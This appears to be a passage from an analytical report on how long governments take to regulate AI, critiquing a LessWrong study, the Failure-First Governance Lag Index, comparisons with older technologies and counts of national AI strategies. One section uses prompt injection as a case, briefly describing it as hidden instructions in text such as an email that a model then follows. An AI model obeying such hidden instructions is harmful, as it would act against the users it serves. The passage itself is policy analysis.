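Separate laws may not be independent either, because governments copy each other. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, brought event history analysis, a family of methods that handles unfinished cases, to the study of how policies spread between American states. They argued that a state is more likely to adopt a lottery once its neighbours have one, partly because the neighbours' experience reduces uncertainty about the effects. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion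 Study?*, note that the usual form of this analysis treats each state as an independent observation and accounts for influence between states only if the researcher adds variables for it. For AI, the clearest example is the EU, where a study that listed all 27 member states separately would count one regulation 27 times.

A study should therefore report the number of separate decisions alongside the number of lags, and recalculate the result with each law left out in turn. In the six-case example, suppose the lags of 24 and 32 months ended with the same law. Without those two cases, the curve reaches 0.50 at month 9, so leaving out one law lowers the median from 24 months to 9.

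### How events get onto the list

Suppose ten technical events took place five years ago. Four led to rules, after 10, 14, 18 and 22 months, and the other six have led to none. A researcher who looks only at events that led to rules would report a median delay of 16 months, while one who collects examples of neglected risks would report that governments did nothing for five years. Across all ten events, 40% led to rules within 22 months, and the median delay cannot be calculated yet because fewer than half have led to rules.

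Both researchers might sincerely describe their lists as "major AI milestones". Hindsight makes the selection hard to notice, because a model looks more important once a law has followed it, and an unregulated risk looks more important after a scandal.

Research on the spread of policies has a similar bias. Mallinson and Jansa note that most studies choose policies that many states adopted, which other scholars have called a "pro-innovation bias". Policies that few states adopted get less attention, such as the Health Care Compact, an agreement between American states that only four had joined when researchers studied it. Mallinson and Jansa's own analysis covers 83 policies that at least 42 states adopted. This sample suits their purpose of seeing how results change as a policy spreads, but it would be a poor guide to how quickly states adopt policies in general.

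The remedy is to select events by a rule that does not refer to policy. The rule could select the first model above each power of ten in training compute, or every model that set a new record on a capability index. Some of these events will look unimportant in hindsight, but they must stay on the list.

### Events that may never need a rule

An open case may never end in a rule. *A Framework for Investigating Event Occurrence* distinguishes two reasons why a case may be censored, meaning still open when the study ends: the event will never happen, or it will happen later. A government may have good reason not to act, for example because an older law already deals with the problem.

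Suppose a study follows eleven events for five years. Seven get a rule, after 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and 42 months, and the other four don't need one because existing law is enough. The median for the seven is 24 months. If the researcher labels the other four "not yet", the median for all eleven is 36 months, a year longer, because the study counts four unneeded rules as still pending.

Mallinson and Jansa suggest cure models as one option. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and never relapse. A cure model estimates the share of cases in which the event will never happen, along with the timing for the rest. Good estimates need a long follow-up, because over a short period a government that will never act looks the same as a slow one. The model also cannot show whether a rule was necessary, so someone has to make that judgement about the governance gap case by case.

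When the reason for an open case is unclear, a researcher can still report what happened up to the closing date. Kaplan and Meier imagined a sample in which half die within a day and the other half are alive after 1,000 days. They would report 50% survival at 1,000 days and make no claim about later survival.

### What to fix in advance

In a sound study, researchers would write down their main choices before looking up any policy dates. These choices would include the rule for selecting technical events, the dated list of events it produces, and the countries included and excluded. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, for instance, excluded 11 strategies because they were not in English.

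Next, the coding rules should define "binding rule" and specify whether an order under an older law counts, which stage of a law ends the lag, and what happens to the case if the government repeals the law. They should also give the grounds for labelling an event "no rule needed" and specify how to treat negative lags. In a Kaplan–Meier calculation, a researcher can enter negative lags as zero, which does not change the median as long as the median is positive.

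Two people should then code every case without seeing each other's answers, and the study should publish how often they agreed. For example, one coder might mark Colorado's 2024 Act as finished in May 2024, when the governor signed it, and another might leave it open because its duties never applied. If two careful coders often disagree like this, the coding rules are too vague.

The closing date matters because one law can change many cases at once. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, so a study of them that closed a day earlier would have recorded every case as open. Researchers who choose the closing date after seeing the data can therefore pick one that gives the result they want. A date chosen beforehand can still be too early. Berry and Berry's data ended in 1986, when 27 states had lotteries, and by 2013, 44 did. Mallinson and Jansa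 also describe a study which found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the effect disappeared when the researchers added later years.

The study should publish the median lag for every reasonable pair of technical and policy dates, like the fifteen lags for the EU AI Act, with the number of open cases beside each median. The median might be several years when the lag ends at enforcement but less than one year when it ends at the first proposal, and readers need to see both figures.

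## What the published measurements found

Only two projects seem to have measured the time between developments in AI and binding rules about them. One is a study that an individual researcher posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. The other is the Governance Lag Index, which a small project called Failure-First compiles. Both cover few cases, and neither has been peer reviewed. The lags they report range from 22 days to almost twelve years, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose and coded their dates.

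### Six milestones in four jurisdictions

The LessWrong study uses three dates: when an AI capability appears, when a government first officially recognises it, and when the first binding rule takes effect. The author looked for these dates for six milestones in the US, the EU, the UK and China, which gives 24 cases. The milestones include ChatGPT, GPT-4, an advance in self-driving cars and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Cases with no binding rule by 31 December 2025 count as open.

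China was fastest in every finished case. It had a binding rule 8.5 months after ChatGPT and 5.0 months after GPT-4. For self-driving cars, China took 9.5 months and the US took 24. China's median was 10.2 months, and the EU's was between 32.1 and 62.2 months. The US and the UK had too few finished cases for a median, and the author found no binding rule for AlphaFold 2 anywhere.

China's lags for ChatGPT and GPT-4 both end on 15 August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. GPT-4's lag is shorter only because OpenAI released it three and a half months after ChatGPT.

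The EU's range also appears to come from one decision. With six milestones, the median lies between the third- and fourth-shortest lags. The low end, 32.1 months, matches the 976 days from ChatGPT's release to the start of the EU's duties for general-purpose models, and the high end, 62.2 months, matches the 1,892 days from the GPT-3 paper to the same date. If those are the two middle lags, the range is the gap between them, not a margin of error. A seventh milestone could have moved the EU's median to either end, 2.7 or 5.2 years, depending on whether its lag was short or long.

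### Two medians for China

Elsewhere in the study, China's median is 31 months instead of 10.2, and the EU's is at least 62. The author attributes the 31 months to a "collapsed milestone analysis", which probably means treating the language models as one milestone, dated from the earliest. China would then have three cases, with a median of about 31 months: self-driving cars at 9.5 months, language models at about 31, and AlphaFold 2, which is still open.

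That is also the time from the GPT-3 paper to 10 January 2023, when China's rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content took effect. Those rules also cover computer-generated text and dialogue, and they took effect 41 days after ChatGPT's release. If they are the right policy to match with GPT-3, they are arguably the right one for ChatGPT too, which would cut China's lag for ChatGPT from 8.5 months to about six weeks.

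Collapsing the milestones makes sense because one law that covers three models is one decision, but it leaves only three cases and triples China's median. Anyone who quotes the study should say which version the figure comes from.

### Where the lags end

The study also gives 51 months for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and describes this as the time from the formal proposal to the passing of binding law. But those months run from April 2021 to August 2025, when the duties started to apply. The EU passed the law in May 2024, about 37 months after the proposal.

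The author counts the 2021 proposal as recognition of ChatGPT, so the recognition lag is minus 19 months and the response lag is 51 months, for a total of 32 months. This method makes early action look like a slower response. If the Commission had proposed nothing until the day of ChatGPT's release and the duties had still started in August 2025, the response lag would have been 32 months instead of 51.

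It also weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that governments recognise new capabilities quickly but are slow to make binding law. The EU fits that pattern only if its 2021 proposal counts as recognising a chatbot that did not yet exist.

A separate comparison of reactions to ChatGPT counts the days from its release to different kinds of event: 120 to a data protection order in Italy, 258 to a regulation taking effect in China, 334 to the signing of President Biden's executive order, and 373 to a political agreement in the EU that was not yet law. The EU's figure would be 610 days if it were measured to entry into force, as China's is. The comparison also puts China's draft rules at about 170 days, but China published them after 132.

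China's lead depends on leaving out action under older laws. If Italy's order to OpenAI counted as the first binding response in the EU, the EU would have responded to ChatGPT before China did. There are still good reasons to report such orders separately.

The requirements of California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after observation ended. If state laws count, a study that closed one day later would have had at least one more US rule to consider.

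AlphaFold 2 may never need a rule of its own. The author is worried about AI-designed toxins that pass the checks DNA suppliers run on their orders. That danger comes mainly from tools that design proteins, and AlphaFold 2 only predicts the shapes of proteins it is given. In an experiment the author cites, some screening software caught as few as 23% of the disguised toxins. After researchers and suppliers worked together to patch the software, it detected as much as 97%, without any new law. The toxins that still get through may justify regulation, but AlphaFold 2's open case in the table is not evidence that they do.

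### The Governance Lag Index

Failure-First studies how AI systems fail, especially those that control robots and vehicles, and sells services based on its research. Its index starts from a documented failure or weakness instead of a model's release. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, defines it with four dates:

GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

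T_doc is the date somebody first documented the failure, T_framework is the date a non-binding framework addressed it, T_enact is the date a law did, and T_enforce is the date a regulator could act. The two middle dates cancel, so the index measures T_enforce − T_doc, the time from a documented failure to working enforcement. This end point is stricter than the one in the LessWrong study.

The dataset grew quickly in early 2026, and the results changed with it.

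| Version | Finished cases | Median | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 events | none | none | none | 3,362 days, to voluntary guidance only |
| 90 events | 9 | 2,032 days | 65 days | 3,008 days |
| 133 events | 1 | none | none | 1,421 days, to a date still in the future |
| 154 events | 14 | 1,310 days | 22 days | 4,309 days |

The best-known figure, a median of 2,032 days (5.6 years), covers only the nine of 90 failures that had reached enforcement. The median for all 90 will depend almost entirely on the other 81.

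The lag could turn out higher or lower once the open cases finish. Some have already waited longer than most of the finished cases did. Others are too recent to have waited that long, since a failure that researchers documented after late summer 2020 could not have reached a lag of 2,032 days by March 2026, when the index appeared. If a new law came into force in 2027 and covered the weaknesses found in 2024 and 2025, those cases would finish with lags of two or three years.

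The nine are also unusual in that four involve self-driving vehicles, which already have a federal safety regulator in the US. The share of older failures that reached enforcement within, say, five years would be more informative than this median.

Failure-First's *State of AI Safety Q1 2026* (2026) reports results for 154 events. The median fell by more than a third, to 3.6 years, when the number of finished cases rose from nine to 14. Adding a few cases can move a median this much, and nothing suggests that governments had become faster.

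When the dataset had ten events, Failure-First (2026) called them insufficient for statistical conclusions. It sensibly asked for at least 30 events with all four dates, across several jurisdictions, before the next substantive analysis. The 154-event version has 14 events with all four dates.

### The longest case and the shortest

In the 90-event version, the longest lag is for COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Failure-First classifies the case as predictive policing, which is a different use of software, and dates the start of binding enforcement to 2024 without naming a jurisdiction.

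No obvious law fits that date. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its first prohibitions applied only from February 2025, and the Act does not govern American courts. Colorado passed its first AI Act in May 2024, but its duties never applied. Failure-First's *Governance Lag Embodied AI* describes the EU's prohibitions as the first binding AI enforcement, which would rule out any enforcement in 2024. It also dates them to February 2026, a year too late.

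A coder could instead end the lag at an earlier event. In July 2016, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS but required written warnings about its limits, including doubts about its accuracy for minority offenders. That binding response came 51 days after ProPublica's report. Whether it was enough is debatable, but a lag of 51 days for Wisconsin, or an open case for states that have done nothing, would be easier to defend than a lag of 3,008 days that isn't tied to any jurisdiction.

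The longest lag among the 154 events is 4,309 days, for tampering with safety settings over Modbus TCP. Modbus is a 1970s communication protocol for industrial equipment. Weaknesses in it matter for robots and factories, but they are weak evidence of how fast governments respond to AI.

The shortest lags involve regulators that already had the necessary powers. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. A near-miss between a Waymo robotaxi and a school bus led to a recall after 65 days. Failure-First attributes the quick recall to a visible incident, media attention and a regulator with authority over the product. Because these cases measure how fast an agency uses an existing power and many of the longer ones measure how long a new law takes, a median of all the lags doesn't describe either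 process.

### One weakness, several lags

Prompt injection shows how much the coding matters. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in text that an AI model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them. Researchers documented it in September 2022.

In the 90-event version, the first framework came 136 days later, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An EU law that covers the problem indirectly followed after 873 days, and there was still no enforcement. In the 133-event version, prompt injection is the only finished case, with a lag of 1,421 days to "pending enforcement". The ten-event version gives the same 1,421 days as the wait for voluntary guidance, although NIST had published its framework more than three years before that period ended.

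Counting 1,421 days from September 2022 gives a date in early August 2026, the EU AI Act's general date of application, which was still months away when Failure-First published the figure. The AI Office has since begun to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, which include adequate cybersecurity for the largest ones, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Whether the lag for prompt injection has ended depends on which of these sets of rules is supposed to cover it.

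Wedd would count the lag as still open, because he looks for a law that specifically requires developers to protect against prompt injection before they deploy a model. Few computer security laws are that specific, because lawmakers usually require adequate protection and leave the methods to standards and regulators. Under Wedd's rule, the lag would continue even if a general duty like this worked well.

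The case also crosses borders. Its framework is American and its law European, so the total is not the lag of any one government.

The index also treats general documents inconsistently. It counts NIST's framework as a response to prompt injection. For a related weakness that researchers described in April 2024, the same framework produces a lag of minus 449 days. Failure-First says this negative lag does not indicate effective protection, which may well be right. But if the framework is too general to protect against the later weakness, it is hard to see why it should count as a response to the earlier one.

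Some of the published percentages are inconsistent. Failure-First reports active enforcement for 13.0% of the 154 failures, or 20 cases. It computes a full lag for only 14 of them, perhaps because the others lack one of the middle dates, though the formula doesn't need those. It also reports enforcement for 4.1% of the 123 failures relevant to robots and other machines, and for 15.8% of "general AI" failures. If the second group is the remaining 31, the two groups contain about ten enforced cases, half the stated total. The paper bases its claim that such machines are nearly four times "less governed" on these two percentages.

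### Comparisons with older technologies

The two projects also compare AI with earlier technologies and reach opposite conclusions. The policy response to AI looks fast in the LessWrong study, which counts 23 years from the first flight in 1903 to federal regulation of aviation in 1926, and 58 years from the telephone's patent to the creation of the Federal Communications Commission. Regulation of nuclear power took four years, which the author attributes to the technology's government origins and the urgency of the threat. Failure-First finds the response to AI slow by comparison, because its figure of 5.6 years exceeds the one to three years it gives for a new type of aircraft.

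*Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, an earlier LessWrong post, distinguishes "regulatory delay", the wait for permission to use a new technology, from "regulatory lag", the wait for rules on a technology already in use. This distinction explains most of the disagreement.

Failure-First's figures for aircraft, reactors and medicines measure delays before a technology may be used. If a regulator takes seven years to approve a new class of drug, nobody may sell it during that time, so patients are not exposed to an unregulated drug. The index's figure for AI measures a lag during which people may already be using the system. Ranking the two together makes a strict approval process look like a slow response to danger.

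Wedd offers a better comparison, from a disaster or a known fault to enforcement. The table sets out all three measures.

| Technology | Invention to first federal law or regulator | Application to approval | Accident or known fault to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 23 years | 1–3 years | 4.5 months (Boeing 737 MAX) |
| Nuclear power | 4 years | 2–4 years | 4 months (Three Mile Island) |
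| Medicines | not given | 3–7 years | about 7 years (Vioxx) |
| Telephone | 58 years | not given | not given |

The regulatory lag in aviation alone can be 23 years, three years or four and a half months. The last figure is the time between the Lion Air crash of October 2018 and the worldwide grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. Failure-First's *Every Industry Has Done This* (2026) wrongly gives the starting point as the second crash, which happened only days before the grounding.

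Even the third column is not a fair comparison for prompt injection, because the 737 MAX count starts at a fatal crash and the prompt injection count starts at a research paper. The closest AI equivalents to the 737 MAX in Failure-First's own data are the Cruise and Waymo incidents, which involved physical danger and a regulator that already existed. Their lags were 22 and 65 days, shorter than the roughly 135 days for the 737 MAX. A fair comparison for prompt injection would be a design flaw that engineers had described before any accident, but the table includes no such case.

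The LessWrong study's comparison has the opposite bias. It measures aviation's lag from a prototype that flew for less than a minute, but it measures one of the AI lags from ChatGPT, a finished consumer product. If it started from a comparable AI prototype, such as the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958, the EU's lag would be 67 years.

The historical end points are also debatable. A comment on the 2013 notes dates British aviation rules to 1920 and Soviet ones to 1921, and suggests a lag of 17 to 23 years. But in 1911, less than eight years after the first flight, Britain passed an Aerial Navigation Act that let the government close areas to aircraft. In the US, Congress put interstate telephone companies under a federal regulator in 1910. If that counts, the telephone's lag falls from 58 years to 34.

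In a similar case, the 2013 notes count six years between 2005, when several driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, and 2011, when Nevada passed a law on self-driving cars. The LessWrong study of 2026 gives the US 24 months for the same technology, presumably counting from a later milestone. Nevada's law also served partly to permit self-driving cars, since Google had pressed for it so that it could test its own.

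High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, shows both a short and a long regulatory lag. Within about five weeks of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission published rules for halting trading. Yet the notes list no American legislation on high-frequency trading by 2013, though such trading had been possible since 1998. As with the robotaxis, an agency used existing powers to respond to an accident much faster than a legislature responded to the technology.

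### Other figures in the literature

Research papers supply a few more numbers, but none is an independent measurement of the lag. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents and found that several took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, the longest taking 664 days. It contrasts this with the fewer than 100 days between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

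Their figure measures the time a bill spends in the legislature. It leaves out the time before anyone proposes a bill, which is part of the lag, and it cannot cover bills that never pass. The examples also have little to do with regulating AI. The 664-day example is the part of a flood forecasting law that sets up research fellowships and mentions AI as a possible topic. Another, at 445 days, is a law on AI training for government procurement staff.

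*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) uses one observed lag, the 610 days from ChatGPT's release to the EU AI Act's entry into force, as the input to a simulation. In the simulation, passing the law a year earlier reduces the "social burden" of AI by 64.2%, while halving the two-year rollout reduces it by 30.3%. But the first change brings the midpoint of the rollout forward by a year and the second by only six months, so the two are almost equally effective per year gained. The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence of how long governments take to regulate AI.

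Two other projects have started with the method instead of a headline figure. The Tyche Institute's *Legal-Temporal Accountability* lists nine timelines from an AI incident to an official response and records what each date stands for. It classes only two of the timelines as intervals and does not claim to give a representative lag. Liu leaves measuring reporting delays and response times to future pilots in particular sectors. The LessWrong study found no peer-reviewed work that uses a consistent method to compare regulatory timelines for AI with those for earlier technologies.

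### What "several years" rests on

The best-supported figure for a lag of several years is the 32 months between ChatGPT's release and the start of the EU's binding duties for general-purpose models. Its dates are public, but it covers only one law. The higher EU figure of 62 months measures the same law from an earlier starting point.

China's record contradicts any general claim that governments need several years to regulate AI. China had binding rules for chatbots within nine months of ChatGPT's release, or within six weeks if its rules on synthetic content count. For the US and the UK, the LessWrong study can establish only a minimum lag. If a country still had no binding rules when observation ended, its lag was at least 37 months from ChatGPT's release. Whether this applies to the US depends on how a coder treats state laws and President Biden's order, which imposed reporting duties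 eleven months after the release and lasted fifteen months.

The Governance Lag Index adds little to this. Its medians of 5.6 and 3.6 years come from only nine and 14 finished cases, respectively. These cases mix new laws with existing legal powers, and at least one has an end date that is hard to defend. The index gives reason to think that many documented weaknesses have no rule aimed specifically at them, but this is a finding about coverage rather than delay.

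Neither project shows that the lag is growing. Failure-First writes that governance is further behind deployment than it has ever been, but doesn't publish year-by-year figures for the lag. In the LessWrong study, later models have shorter lags, mostly because the same law covered several models at once.

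## National AI strategies compared with the growth of models

Few governments have passed binding rules on general-purpose AI, so the lag to such rules can be measured for only a few of them. National AI strategies are far more common. Most governments that published one did so before ChatGPT's release or within a month of it, though few can have had models like ChatGPT in mind.

### Seven in ten before ChatGPT

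For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Benjamin Faveri and Brie Bhasin searched for the national AI strategies of 205 states, including some outside the UN. They report that 49 countries had a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. About 72% of the strategies (68 of 95) were therefore public by the end of 2022, 31 days after ChatGPT's release.

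| End of | Countries with a strategy | Share of 205 states | A leading language model of the time | Its training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 49 | 24% | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2022 | 68 | 33% | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2025 | 95 | 46% | Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

About half of the 95 countries published an AI strategy while the leading language model's training compute was still less than a thousandth of Grok 4's.

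It is hard to check whether the three counts are comparable. Faveri and Bhasin give no source for the two earlier ones, and their appendix lists countries without years. It also lists 93 countries with a strategy instead of 95, and 32 with one in progress instead of 30. At least two of those 32 look misplaced, because Vietnam published a strategy in January 2021 and New Zealand did so in July 2025. However, Faveri and Bhasin do give years for the 74 documents they read closely, and 51 of them (69%) date from before 2023, so "about seven in ten" is probably right.

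Of the 95 states that had a national AI strategy at the end of 2025, 68 (72%) already had one at the end of 2022. This share excludes the 110 of 205 states that still had no strategy, down from 137 three years earlier. Because they are more than half of the total, the median lag for all states cannot yet be calculated. The 72% will also fall as more strategies appear. If the 30 in progress were all published, it would drop to 54%, with no change in how early the first governments acted. A missing strategy is not necessarily a policy failure, since the 205 include states such as the Holy See and Abkhazia.

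### What the strategies contain

Faveri and Bhasin recorded which themes appear in each of the 74 documents. Support for AI research appears in 71 and the ethical use of AI in 68. Building national capacity is a goal in 61, and becoming a leader in AI is a goal in 59. Human rights are a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 documents concentrate on legislation and regulation.

Their list of themes has no entry for general-purpose models or training compute. They built it from what they found in the texts, so the omission suggests that few strategies discuss such models at length. Searching the documents for "foundation model" and similar terms would provide better evidence than this indirect inference.

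Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, analysed the strategies of 25 countries and found that promoting innovation is the dominant priority. Research capacity and computing infrastructure also get sustained attention, and most countries leave technical standards to existing international bodies. However, the LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* describes a text analysis in which countries combine priorities in more ways than the usual American, European and Chinese models suggest.

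A 2019 strategy that funds research centres is a weak match for ChatGPT because it shows only that a government had noticed AI in general. The EU's 2021 proposal was also a doubtful match, but it at least contained duties that would apply to chatbots.

Governments may also fail to carry out the strategies they publish. Stanford HAI warns that its map of national strategies shows "policy intent rather than actual progress". Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the *Government AI Readiness Index* for the consultancy Oxford Insights, find that many countries still lack dedicated funding for AI.

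*Building an AI World* (2018), by CIFAR, the research organisation that runs Canada's AI strategy, lists Mexico among the 18 countries that had followed Canada with some form of strategy by November 2018. A new Mexican government took office that December and did not continue the plan, and Stanford HAI now lists Mexico's strategy as under development. Mexico's strategy therefore dates from more than four years before ChatGPT if lag is measured with CIFAR's list, and is still unfinished if it is measured with Stanford's.

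Many other governments have rewritten their strategies. In *The second generation of national AI strategies*, Radu counted eight countries that had published updates when just over 60 had a strategy. Faveri and Bhasin write that by 2025 most major economies had updated theirs or were doing so, often giving more weight to computing power, data and safety. Canada published its first strategy in March 2017, 68 months before ChatGPT's release. It published an update in June 2022 and a new strategy in June 2026, about 42 months after the release. A list of first strategies would record Canada as the earliest country, although only its 2026 strategy could take account of ChatGPT.

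### Why the counts differ

Radu counts more than 80 countries with an official strategy by mid-2025, while the other study counts 95 by the end of that year. The extra six months explain little of the difference, since only five of the 74 documents date from 2025. But "more than 80" is inexact, and the lists come from different sources. Radu combined her own data with data from the OECD and Our World in Data. She has also written a working paper on these strategies for the World Bank, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies* (2026).

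The disagreement is larger for earlier years. The World Economic Forum's *How countries can build an effective AI strategy* (2022) reports that Stanford counted 32 published strategies and 22 in development in 2021. That is 17 fewer published strategies than Faveri and Bhasin give for the end of 2020. Oxford Insights' 2021 index is much closer to their figure, with 30% of 160 countries, or about 48, having a strategy, according to Digital Watch's *2021 Government AI Readiness Index released*. *G20.AI*, a July 2022 study by the Indian think tank ORF, gives a figure of more than 60, which also fits a total of 68 at the end of that year.

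The number of national AI strategies depends on the definition used. Faveri and Bhasin count any document that is strictly about AI and covers the whole country, even if it is titled an action plan or a policy framework. They exclude digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector, such as Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service. Iida and colleagues cite this Canadian strategy as an example of governments putting AI strategies into action. CIFAR used a looser definition in 2018 and counted 19 countries, including Canada, while only eight of Faveri and Bhasin's 74 documents date from 2017 and 2018.

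Draft strategies also cause confusion. Faveri and Bhasin list South Africa among the countries with a strategy, but Stanford HAI lists the country's strategy as still in development. The government withdrew its draft policy in April 2026 without adopting it. An Oxford Insights article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that the index's "vision" indicator covers countries that are still creating a strategy as well as those that have one, so anyone who reads a positive score as a published strategy will count drafts.

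Faveri and Bhasin say they counted each update as an additional strategy, but they also describe the 95 as countries. This matters for the 72% figure because updates tend to be recent, so counting them would make the early share look too small.

Excluding strategies that were not in English affects the study's findings on content more than its totals. The study reports excluding 11 such strategies, but its appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as not in English. Six of those are in Spanish, so the results on themes may not hold for much of Latin America.

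A trend should be calculated from a single list. Dividing Stanford's count of 32 by the later total of 95 would suggest that 34% of the strategies date from before 2021, whereas Faveri and Bhasin's own figures give 52%.

### What middle powers have made binding

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what governments require rather than the aims in their strategies. It defines a middle power as a country or bloc that has no developer of the most advanced models but has some influence over how people use them. The twenty jurisdictions include the EU, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Canada.

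The researchers examined 101 documents issued up to 30 July 2026 and recorded every provision on general-purpose AI covering four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of provisions are in binding law. Only the EU has binding, economy-wide laws in all four areas. Brazil also has binding provisions, but those on risk assessment, testing and incident reporting apply only to particular sectors, such as the courts. Japan and Kenya also cover all four areas, but without binding law. Chile and Nigeria have only proposed provisions, and South Africa has none.

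Binding duties seldom apply to the companies that build models. Of 136 provisions on testing, six are in binding law, and two of those apply to a model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea. According to the paper's abstract, only the EU has such a duty, which contradicts the paper's findings on South Korea. Outside the EU, no binding law in force requires developers to report serious incidents. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use and only 24 forbid a capability, so in most cases a regulator can act only after someone has misused a model.

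Measured from ChatGPT's release, Canada's policy lag is minus 68 months if the endpoint is its first national AI strategy, but at least 44 months if the endpoint is a binding duty to assess large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Canada had not adopted such a duty when the mapping closed.

The mapping leaves out defence, court decisions and most laws that cover AI in general, so a blank does not mean that companies are unregulated. It also builds on concepts from the EU AI Act, and Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's high score. Non-binding rules can be effective too. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". If that is generally true, a lag measured to the first binding rule overstates how long Japan took to influence companies.

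### A starting date for countries that import their models

Iida and colleagues expect a clearer divide between a few "model makers" and the many "model takers", which manage the effects of models built elsewhere. For a model taker, the lag could start when a model is released anywhere, when it becomes available in the country, or when many people there use it.

A model's release and its widespread use in a country can be years apart. Generative AI quickly reached hundreds of millions of users, but low-income countries are behind, according to the SME Finance Forum's *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces a World Bank handbook for governments. If chatbot use reaches a tenth of a country's workers two years after ChatGPT's release, and a law on that use takes effect a year later, the lag is 36 months from the release but only 12 from the date use reached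 a tenth. Setting the threshold at a fifth of workers would change the lag again.

AI use also varies within Europe. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of generative AI at work in 35 European countries, compares jobs by how much of their work such tools could affect. Workers in the most exposed jobs use AI more than other workers, and this gap is much larger in countries where more people use AI than in low-use countries such as Romania and Portugal. The correlation between a country's overall use and the size of its gap is 0.89, partly because the gap cannot be large where hardly anyone uses AI.

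The study also found that workers in exposed jobs are more likely to start using AI in countries where workplace training is common. If training causes some of that use, a government that pays for training makes the date from which its policy lag is measured earlier. That government would then seem slower to regulate than one that did nothing to promote AI.

Measuring lag from the date a model becomes available locally has a similar weakness, and China is an extreme case. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT there, so a lag measured from ChatGPT's local release has no start date. If the lag is measured from the release of the first widely available Chinese chatbot instead, it is negative, because Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after China's interim measures on generative AI took effect. Baidu had been waiting for official clearance, so the rules helped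 determine the start date for measuring their own lag.

The right date to measure from depends on the problem that the policy addresses. Unfair hiring software does no harm in a country until employers there use it, so a rule for employers can reasonably be measured from local use. But criminals abroad can use a model to attack a country's hospitals before anyone in that country has tried it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A developer's choices in training largely determine whether a model can produce them, but the images can turn up anywhere. The date of world release fits dangers like these best. It is also the only one of the three dates that a government importing its models cannot change, which makes it the better default for comparing countries.

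### Models, attention or other countries' policies

Even a well-measured lag does not show that a policy was a response to a model. Governments may act because the technology has changed, because the public has started to care, or because other governments have acted.

The LessWrong study looked for an effect of attention on AI regulation, using a database of world news, Google search data and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. Regulatory events rose from an average of 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 a month afterwards. News coverage of AI was at its most positive in the same period, which counts against the idea that alarming stories drive regulation.

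The author also tested which of these series helped predict the others. Once searches were taken into account, the amount of news coverage did not help predict regulatory events. Searches predicted more positive coverage (p = 0.006, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a strong result), but coverage did not predict searches (p = 0.905). The tests did not settle the main question of whether attention leads to regulation or both simply rose along with the technology.

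The data could hardly have settled the question. The two rates imply about 14 events in the eight years before ChatGPT's release and about 37 in the three years after, and most of the increase follows that one date. Many other things changed around then. For example, the EU AI Act was moving through negotiations that had begun long before.

The result also depends on which events the list includes. Before ChatGPT, the list averages only 0.15 events a month. It must leave out most national strategies, because the 68 published by the end of 2022 would alone average about 0.7 a month. Adding all the strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's count would raise the rate to roughly 0.9 a month before ChatGPT and 1.75 after, so the increase would be about twofold instead of nearly sevenfold.

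Governments did not publish a surge of AI strategies after ChatGPT. The same count of 74 documents includes 19 from 2021 and 2022, or 9.5 a year, and 27 from the next three years, or 9 a year. Governments published the most in 2019, before GPT-3, so neither large language models nor public excitement about them can explain the peak.

New strategies have appeared more slowly since then, perhaps partly because most rich countries had already published theirs. Stanford HAI finds that more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. Without ChatGPT, countries might have adopted fewer strategies.

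Copying is a plausible explanation for the early wave of strategies. Stanford HAI names policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to another, as one reason for the growth in strategies, along with international cooperation and technical assistance. Faveri and Bhasin find that African Union members' strategies resemble the AU's own strategy more closely than EU members' strategies resemble the EU's. They suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the regional strategy as a template.

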